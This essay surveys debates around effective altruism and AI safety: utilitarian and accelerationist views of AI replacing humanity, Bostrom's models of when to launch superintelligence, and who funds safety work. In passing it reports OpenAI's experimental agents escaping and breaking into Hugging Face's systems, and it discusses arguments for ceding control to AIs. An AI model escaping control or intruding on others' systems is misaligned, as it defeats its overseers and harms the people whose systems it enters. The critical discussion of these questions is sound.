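Hendrycks classes Sutton, Page and Verdon as accelerationists, people who want as much intelligence and complexity in the universe as possible, whether or not it makes anyone happy. So the three who come closest to welcoming the end of humanity are not among the people he classes as utilitarians. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said they see it as "the natural next step in evolution", which is the accelerationists' reason.

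The two groups are not completely separate. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", a word Peter Singer made famous in his utilitarian defence of animals. Page may have borrowed the idea of impartiality between species from utilitarianism without accepting the rest of the theory.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They recommend it because total utilitarians would get nearly everything they want and humans would still be far richer than they are today. Hendrycks says this leaves humanity in "a terrarium", but on Bostrom's count of 10^13 stars in the local supercluster, humanity's share would be about a billion stars. Hendrycks's underlying point still holds, because someone who cares only about total wellbeing and has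 to choose between the two groups would choose the AIs. But Shulman, at least, doesn't care only about total wellbeing, since he and Thornley also wrote the cost-benefit case for protecting people now alive.

Hendrycks relies on Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, for the number of people who welcome replacement by AI. Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be "morally superior", and about 5 per cent because AI will be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's estimates. Hendrycks counts the 10 per cent as utilitarians, but many of them may not be, because a being can be morally superior to us without being happier.

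Hendrycks's documentary evidence is better. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk concerns the loss of intelligent life that began on Earth, which might include a civilisation of happy machines. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used a separate term, "hx-risk", for human extinction. Hendrycks thinks the distinction served to play down human extinction, but it could equally have served people who cared about human extinction and wanted a word for it.

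The charge that utilitarians favour replacement therefore rests mainly on inference from their theory. Hendrycks comes close to admitting this when he writes that perhaps none of the AI company figures he names would endorse human extinction. He suspects that accelerationists hide their views, and mentions an xAI employee who left the company after posting some of his own. But he also says that utilitarians can speak openly without causing controversy. If so, the shortage of open endorsements probably means that few of them want humanity gone. There is more direct evidence for a narrower charge, because Adelstein has argued that people should hand control to AIs on the grounds that AIs are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. That would alarm most people who worry about losing control of AI, even if nobody died.

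### How effective altruists answered

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the member who posted Hendrycks's essay called it a fair stereotype and said effective altruists need an answer. Others found it odd to accuse a movement that worries about extinction "almost obsessively" of being relaxed about it. One said a utilitarian can favour human control because AIs may have no feelings, may suffer, or may fail to build a flourishing future. Another said that even someone who wants to fill the universe with happy AIs must solve alignment first, because a misaligned system will pursue whatever arbitrary goals it has. Someone replied that such a system might be very good at making itself happy.

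The point about alignment is strong. It means that, for now, a utilitarian who wants a future of blissful digital minds and a parent who wants grandchildren should support the same precautions. It doesn't cover Hendrycks's scenario, in which a utilitarian believes the AI already has the right values and releases it against the public's wishes. The remaining disagreement is about who should hold power once the technical problem is solved or someone believes it is.

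Commenters also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. He suggests replacing it with Eigenism, a theory that says we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. One commenter pointed out that this might justify favouring one's own race or sex, and that a table in the theory's founding paper gives the family dog about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Eigenism is therefore unlikely to appeal to people who find utilitarianism inhuman.

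Hendrycks's political remedy is more worrying than his philosophical one. He writes that once AI does most AI research, companies will need their human experts less, and the government could then block "utilitarian insider threats" inside them. He doesn't explain how officials would identify a utilitarian, or why they should block only people with that belief. His democratic objection is much easier to accept. The moral views of a few thousand employees shouldn't determine everyone's future, whether those employees believe in utilitarianism or Eigenism.

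### Rao's "EA formation"

In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) criticizes how effective altruists think and says less about what they want. He has known the rationalist community for nearly twenty years and has many friends in it. He groups effective altruism with rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry under the name "EA formation", much as Gebru and Torres do with their bundle. He thinks most of the formation's stated aims are good. He hypothesizes that its troubles and its influence both come from combining very abstract moral reasoning, based on little evidence, with a strong urge to act on the conclusions.

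Rao's best argument is that the formation is very good at doubting the numbers inside a model but hardly able to acknowledge doubts about the model itself. Greaves and MacAskill doubt a number when they test their case against a much lower chance of catastrophe. A person might also doubt whether adding up future lives is a sensible way to value the future at all, and changing the number cannot express that doubt.

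This is partly unfair. MacAskill and Ord wrote a book with the philosopher Krister Bykvist on how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, and Greaves and MacAskill discuss several objections to their own framework. But the book's main proposal is to give each theory a probability and weigh the options accordingly, which is largely the habit Rao complains about.

Rao wants other people to check the formation's growing power, and his definition of membership makes a clean break hard to imagine. He defines members by whether these ideas have shaped how they think, so an AI safety group that stopped mentioning effective altruism but kept ranking projects by expected value would still belong.

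### The same separation, seen from inside

In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (May 2025), Mjreard described a "tidal wave" of effective altruists who have dropped the name and now say they just work on AI safety. They treat the movement's ideas, which led them to this work, as something they no longer need. Unlike Hendrycks, who fears that AI safety has too much of effective altruism's philosophy in it, Mjreard fears that it will soon have too little.

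The post opens with an account, which Mjreard says is fictionalised, of a retreat held by a local group that had changed its name. Only three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian or vegan, where Mjreard would once have expected 70 per cent. Most responded politely to a talk on earning money in order to give it away, but a few were offended. A more telling example is 80,000 Hours, which used to help people compare causes and now concentrates on AI. Mjreard takes this to mean that the organisation considers the comparison finished, and if that was a mistake, fewer people are now in a position to notice it.

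Mjreard also worries about what "AI safety" will come to mean. BlueDot, which trains newcomers to the field, offered a summary of AI risks that listed discrimination, copyright and worker exploitation before anything Mjreard regards as a real risk. Some graduates of its course seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not object to that summary, because they think all of those harms belong to the field. Mjreard takes it as a sign that organisations are softening their message to gain recruits and influence, and may forget why they wanted the influence. A commenter suggested three ways this happens: people keep seeing more influence to gain and never use it, their new colleagues gradually change what they care about, or they chase status, which in the wider world doesn't come from preventing extinction.

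Mjreard didn't think the movement had reached a crisis, and accepted that not everyone in AI safety needs to say publicly where they got the idea. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the worry is reasonable. People who chose AI safety because it seemed to do the most good have a reason to keep checking whether it still does. That reason doesn't apply to those who joined because AI is dangerous, and they may not need it.

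In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill proposed that the movement take on the neglected problems of a world with AGI, including concentrated human power, AI persuasion and the welfare of AI systems. Some people instead see the movement as a legacy that will fade away, and others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill's proposal would give effective altruists a purpose distinct from AI safety, but it would also have them work on the moral status of machines, the subject Hendrycks least wants them to work on.

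### "It would be false to say EA is AI safety"

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the movement's official reply in November 2026. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he told the news agency AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health has received much more money for many years. His reply corrects a common error but doesn't answer Williams or Hendrycks, who object to the movement's influence over AI. The movement could have that influence even if it spent most of its money on global health.

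Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at the movement's New York conference, had found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but later decided he was wrong. He said that without the pioneers in effective altruism, nobody would take the issue very seriously today. "Nobody" is too strong, given Russell and Hinton, but the movement does deserve credit for funding the work when hardly anyone else would. That past funding is a weak reason to let the same people lead now, though it does count against the idea that they were never serious about the danger.

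Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has worked on AI policy, thinks critics are judging the movement by its loudest members. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, reserves the word "doomers" for people who think AI is more than 50 per cent likely to kill everyone, and says they are a minority even within AI safety. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on topics such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. Olvera suspects that many of the loudest members privately think the risk is lower and "convey certainty to spur action", which strikes much of the field as dishonest.

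This evidence comes from one person's circle and depends heavily on the 50 per cent threshold. Many researchers in the survey Alexander cites would fall below it even though they see a one-in-ten chance of extinction or permanent loss of control, which most people would consider high enough to count as doom. Olvera also reports that AI safety now trains its own recruits, that many of them join because of AI and not because of effective altruism, and that it is "becoming a separate movement" in practice. If so, the field may get new leaders without anyone organising a break, though any who take jobs at Anthropic will also be offered shares.

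## Whether leaving out future generations changes how much caution is right

Someone with no interest in the far future can agree with a longtermist that AI safety deserves money and talent and still disagree about delaying superintelligence. To a longtermist, a delay of a few decades matters very little if it makes humanity's survival even slightly more likely. But many people now alive would die during that delay, some of them from diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

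### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom, who made the best-known case for patience, examines the case for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and about 170,000 people die every day as things are.

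His simplest model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

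(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so this gives the same 97 per cent if quality of life stays the same. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

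In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that the model shows that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions. One of those assumptions is that a year of life in the thirtieth century is worth as much as next year, though many people would discount distant years.

Bostrom doesn't state how a discount rate would change the 97 per cent limit, but it can be calculated from his death rates. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a constant annual death rate m, the present value of a life is 1/(m + 0.03) years instead of 1/m. This is about 18.2 years without superintelligence and 32.6 with it, so the limit falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 15 per cent. Many people who worry about AI put the risk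 above 15 per cent, and on these assumptions they should refuse an immediate launch for their own sake.

### When to launch

The choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious option, which is to wait until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. His solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

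(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety improves, expressed as a continuous rate. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch comes when the risk is down to about 19 per cent. If the risk is below that already, the model recommends launching at once. The table gives some of the waiting times, with and without a 3 per cent discount rate.

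| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Same, with discounting | Risk falls 10% a year | Same, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 29 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is under five years even when the starting risk is 99 per cent. Long waits are best when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly, but by enough to justify the delay.

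Discounting lengthens the wait before launch in this model, which may seem odd because longtermists usually oppose discounting. A successful launch would give people now alive centuries of extra life. Those years are far in the future, so discounting reduces their value, but it barely changes the loss from dying soon. The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch is much better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

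Bostrom also considers people who are reluctant to gamble with their lives. Few of us would accept a coin flip that either doubled our remaining years or killed us immediately. He models this caution by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before. This lengthens the wait somewhat, but the risk remaining at launch is still high. For example, with a 3 per cent discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, someone who starts with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

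In Bostrom's most detailed models, safety research makes moderate progress until AGI exists, speeds up greatly for a few months because researchers can study the real system, and then slows down again. The best pause usually comes after AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a little over a year. It is often also best to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes will remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months. That rate is a reasonable guess, but it is untested because nobody has yet had such a system to study.

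### The price of a year

A simpler calculation, which is not in Bostrom's paper, counts only deaths among people now alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. Delaying superintelligence by a year would therefore save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. Even this calculation is tilted towards haste, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived.

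The calculation also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's waiting times. To give people an average of 40 more years at a constant death rate, his model has 2.5 per cent of them die every year. The real share is less than a third of that, because most people die old. His model therefore overstates deaths during short delays more than threefold. With the real death rate in his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly a decade. His general method still works after this correction, but it gives much less reason to hurry.

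The reduction in risk that would justify a year's delay also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should accept the delay if it lowers the risk by 0.07 percentage points, while a patient with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would want it to lower the risk by ten. Bostrom therefore says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would also favor an earlier launch. He rejects the view, which would support a later launch, that people who have reached about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. He thinks old people value extra years less only when those years bring illness and loneliness.

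On the impersonal view, which counts future generations, a very small cut in existential risk is enough to justify a year's delay. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut of one millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million lives. That is more than the 62 million deaths in a year, so a cut of that size would justify waiting a year. Someone who agrees on every fact about AI but counts only people now alive would need a cut about 760,000 times as large.

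### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom acknowledges most of his paper's limits. It leaves out future generations, and he says the later work that would include them may never get done. It also omits what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds, though he thinks they matter. He advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. Asked about the moral view behind the numbers, he said he would not argue that it is correct, and called it one possible part of a more complicated ethics.

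He also says that the models don't imply any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work into military programmes and less cooperative countries. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI could leap ahead when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, so such a pause would be short.

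### Barnett and the asteroid

The longtermist case for delay depends on the assumption that an AI takeover would destroy most of the far future's value. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, disputes this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He contrasts AI with an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, and all the lives that could have followed would be lost. AI systems that killed everyone would probably still exist afterwards, and they might build their own civilisation and settle the stars.

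Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but the far future would not be empty if the successors had lives of value. An impartial utilitarian, who does not care whether happy beings are human, could not then count 10^23 lost future lives as a reason for delay. They would be left comparing the people AI might kill with the people it might save. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians who reason this way will let AI replace us. Barnett thinks the same reasoning removes the main argument for waiting, though he doesn't welcome replacement.

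He would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and would refuse a decade's delay that lowered it by one point. Both answers fit the break-even figure of 0.76 points a year. He says nearly a billion people would die during the decade's delay, though at Bostrom's rate it would be about 620 million.

He also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and he thinks AI is improving in the same way. When he wrote this in January 2026, he could point to models that had become better at following their safety rules. The escape of OpenAI's experimental agents that July counts against this view, although it was the sort of failure that engineers can learn from.

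David Denkenberger replied that the argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, because any sizeable difference, multiplied across the stars, would make the stakes enormous again. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it, in which case humans would rule for a little longer, a negligible gain on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger said that even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently would be enough. On Barnett's figure of 10^23 lives, a one-in-a-billion chance is worth 10^14 expected lives, over ten thousand times the number of people now alive.

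Denkenberger's arithmetic is right. Barnett distrusts such calculations because he thinks claims about a policy's effects over billions of years are not credible, whether the policy concerns AI or housing. But his own argument also relies on a belief about the very distant future, that AI successors would do about as well as we would. He regards doubts about machine consciousness as confused. Someone who sees even a one-in-ten chance that the successors would feel nothing should count a takeover as an expected loss of a tenth of the future's value, unless they also see some chance that the successors would be much better off than humans. On the impersonal view, that loss would be worse than any delay governments could impose.

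To replace us, AI must also be able to survive without us. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use a less advanced AI to design a biological weapon. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the AI. Barnett's argument doesn't apply to such a catastrophe because, as with the asteroid, no AI would be left to replace us.

### Who agreed to the operation?

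Bostrom is one of the thinkers who have most influenced Häggström's views on AI, and the paper shocked him. Häggström, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65, accepts that a well-behaved superintelligence could greatly extend life. But he insists on people's informed consent before anyone builds it, and objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He wants the support of a solid majority of the world's people, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of death in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was crazy.

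Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can study what a choice would do for people without saying who should make it. That is true, but it makes surgery a poor comparison, because we let patients take terrible risks with their own lives, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's. Leaving future people out of the calculation doesn't give anyone the right to risk the lives of people who exist now.

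Some of those people might also gain nothing. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why everybody would get the treatment, given how unequal access to medicine is now. Suppose only one person in a hundred got it. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 53.6, and Bostrom's formula would still permit a 25 per cent risk of extinction. But the other 99 would bear that risk without gaining any years, so they should accept no risk for the sake of a longer life. Bostrom's formula can't account for this objection because it uses averages, and he leaves the question of who benefits to others.

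Häggström is also angry about how people may use the paper. The paper states that it makes no recommendations, but its readers will remember the surgery and the slogan. He fears that policymakers and people like Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might take its calculations literally. In 2016 he raised much the same objection to the opposite extreme, Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives.

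### What living people want

Bostrom's calculations count years of life and their quality, but people want other things too. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, observed that many people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. People alive now have these wishes, so excluding future generations is no reason to ignore these wishes.

Bostrom says a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for love between living people, but the wish that humanity should continue doesn't cancel out, because hardly anyone wishes the opposite. He says this wish belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. But a person who cares what happens after their death would lose something if everyone died, and a view that gives weight to the wishes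 of the living ought to count that loss.

How much people care about future generations is less clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living out happy lives. He is confident that almost any politician would call this a terrible catastrophe. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible people. Habryka agreed that they don't care about both equally, but replied that this is far from indifference.

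In the model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One commenter rebuilt the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 19 per cent to about 6. For the best wait to be at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considers, people would have to be willing to give up half of their life expectancy.

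### Whether the cures will come, and from what

The case for haste also depends on superintelligence producing benefits quickly. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, wrote that a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval even if an AI invents it instantly, and that a clever AI would still need laboratories and still make mistakes. If AGI came in 2030, he would not expect it to have much effect on the drugs we use until the early 2040s.

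Delaying superintelligence by a year would push every cure back by a year even if trials are slow, so slow trials alone don't reduce the expected harm from delay. That harm is smaller if the cures might never come. If there is only an even chance that superintelligence would prevent today's deaths, the cut in risk needed to offset a year's delay falls from 0.76 percentage points to 0.38.

Delay would also do less harm if safer tools could supply the cures. Guy Raveh suggested speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the general-purpose language models that cause most of the worry. Barnett doesn't think this would work. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because hospitals also needed industries that did not yet exist, such as helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose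 agents to build such industries, and says their usefulness is what makes them dangerous.

Guthmann may be right that narrow tools alone won't cure ageing. But they can strengthen the case for delay without matching superintelligence, because every death they prevent reduces the harm done by waiting. In Bostrom's example, if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. That delay would harm people now alive less than a ten-year delay would under present conditions. Bostrom thinks near-AGI systems are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, for much the same reason as Guthmann, but he regards progress against ageing as a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile.

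### Which policies depend on the moral view

Most measures to make AI safer don't require much delay, and both views support them. The spending that Shulman and Thornley propose, for example, passes their cost-benefit test when it counts only the lives of present Americans. The views diverge when safety requires many years of delay.

| Policy | Counting only people now alive | Counting future generations as well |
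|---|---|---|
| More research on safety and better tests | Yes | Yes |
| A pause of months or a year to test a system before launch | Yes, if the risk is more than slight | Yes, and longer if the risk keeps falling |
| Holding back a system that keeps failing its safety tests | Yes | Yes |
| Faster work on ageing and disease with safer tools | Yes; it saves lives and makes waiting cheaper | Yes, as long as the tools are safe |
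| A ten-year delay that removes one point of extinction risk | No, on deaths alone | Yes |
| Reaching AGI sooner | Often, on Bostrom's figures | Only if speed makes survival more likely |
| A ban that never ends | Only if the risk stays very high | Only if the risk stays very high, or humanity can flourish without superintelligence |

The right-hand column assumes that a future run by AI would be much worse than one run by humans. A utilitarian who agrees with Barnett about AI successors belongs closer to the middle column. Someone who considers only people alive today but badly wants humanity to continue belongs closer to the right-hand column.

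The moral view about future generations can also become unimportant if the estimated risk is very high. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want a worldwide ban with no end date, and regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If they are right, people now alive have strong reason to support the ban for their own sake. With a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's own formula gives a recommended wait of 31 years without discounting and 93 years with it.

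If the estimated risk is lower, the moral view matters a great deal. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent over the next hundred years. If pausing could remove all of that risk, a pause of up to about 13 years would be worthwhile for people now alive, counting only deaths. Anyone who accepts Ord's figure but wants a 50-year pause needs a further reason, such as concern for future generations, doubt that AI will bring the hoped-for cures, or the belief that nobody may take such a risk without asking the people it endangers.

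## How many of the people and how much of the money come from effective altruism

A person can favour AI safety, or even a fifty-year pause in AI development, without being an effective altruist or a longtermist. There are decent records of who funds work in the field, but hardly any of how many people in it are effective altruists or longtermists.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites the grant as an example of effective altruism's influence on the AI race. OpenAI later said it had raised roughly $135 million in total donations as a nonprofit, so this grant made up more than a fifth of them.

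Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also had close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. His housemates Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties at the time.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant because it wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety. But OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race that many safety researchers now want to slow, so a critic could just as reasonably count the grant as money for building AI. Anyone who adds up spending on AI safety has to decide how to classify grants like this one.

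### What FTX gave, and what its collapse took away

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made him a billionaire. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) recounts how MacAskill took Bankman-Fried to lunch in 2012 and persuaded him to seek a high income to give away. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, for AI safety, protection against pandemics and other work on the long-term future.

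FTX collapsed in November 2022 because it could not return its customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund might never pay them what it had promised. Some groups gave back money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay the $26.8 million it had received that year. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for several weeks and then raised its standard for grants, since the same projects were now competing for less money.

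*Historical EA funding data* (2025) adds up the published grants of several of the movement's funders. One reader used it to estimate that, after inflation, grants for longtermist causes and existential risk fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while grants for global health fell by 9 per cent and grants for animal welfare by 23 per cent. The data leave out the Future Fund's grants, so the actual fall in longtermist money was larger.

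During the shortage, which was temporary, the field depended even more on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. The collapse also hurt effective altruism's reputation. The movement had grown steadily until 2022, eNCA reported. After several difficult years, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said, "We're on an up right now".

### Who pays for AI safety now

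Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its spending on AI has since grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving.

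These are commitments, and some cover several years. For example, the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two. Spending in 2026 will therefore be lower than the headline figure.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the other main philanthropic funders, though many of its figures are best guesses from public information. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn of Skype. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, and 86 per cent of that money ($29 million) was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The table combines these sources.

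| Source of money | 2025 | 2026, expected | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Strong |
| Longview Philanthropy, mostly as adviser to rich donors | $60 million | $350 million | Strong |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | Strong |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | About $30 million | Partial; Tallinn is closer to the rationalists |
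| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Weak |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Weak |
| Smaller funds | About $19 million | At least $30 million | Mostly strong |
| **Philanthropy in total** | **About $500 million** | **About $1.8 billion** | |
| Government institutes | No comparable total | No comparable total | Varies |
| AI companies | Not published | Not published | Varies |

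On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and will supply about 56 per cent in 2026. Funders with only weak ties to effective altruism supplied about 2 per cent in 2025 and should supply about 15 per cent in 2026. Most of that increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its $250 million is a rough figure for AI safety spending, because the programme it comes from also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The table also double-counts some money, such as Coefficient Giving's donations to smaller funds that make their own grants.

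Effective altruists and their allies provide most of the donated money, but donations pay for only part of the work. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Adding these sums would not give a world total, because governments have since expanded and renamed some of these bodies, and each defines its job differently.

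The companies' spending is a bigger gap. They employ many of the best-known safety researchers and provide the computing power those researchers use, but they don't publish what this costs. They would also struggle to separate that cost from the cost of ordinary product work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. One per cent of that is more than all the foundations in the table together spent on safety work in 2025.

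Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on safety work depends on how much companies and governments spend, and those figures are missing. If companies and governments together spend as much as philanthropists do, Coefficient Giving pays for 28 per cent of the total in 2026. If they spend four times as much, its share is 11 per cent. The share would be smaller under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of safety work, which includes work on bias, privacy and the braking of self-driving cars.

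The philanthropic share matters most for work that companies can't credibly do themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the chief scientist of Redwood Research helped conduct an independent investigation. An investigator like that needs to be paid by someone other than OpenAI, at present probably a funder with roots in effective altruism.

### Does global health still get more?

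*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) is the best check on Robinson's statement that global health "gets much more money than AI" from the movement. It uses figures that Moore gathered from more than 70 organisations for Giving What We Can. The movement directed about $2 billion to effective charities in 2025, with about half going to global health and 30 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Global health therefore received about $1 billion and AI safety less than $600 million, though the split is rough and Moore made it with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

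Robinson was therefore right about 2025, and even more clearly right about 2024, when catastrophic risks received only about 20 per cent of the $1.2 billion total. But global health leads mainly because of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that moved about $490 million in 2025, all of it for that cause. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, gives about half of its money to catastrophic risks and 35 per cent to global health.

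His statement is probably out of date for 2026. The funders in the table with strong or partial ties to effective altruism expect to commit about $1.5 billion to AI safety this year, and global health funding would have to grow by half to match that. It is growing, and GiveWell has announced that Coefficient Giving will set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends. Some of the AI commitments will also be spent in later years. Even so, global health is unlikely to still be getting "much more".

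The answer also depends on who counts as an effective altruist funder. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* pointed out that all sorts of donors support the charities effective altruists recommend, and that rigorous testing of aid programmes is older than the movement. Counting those donors would make global health's lead much larger, though it would be odd to credit the movement with their money.

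### What surveys can tell us about the people

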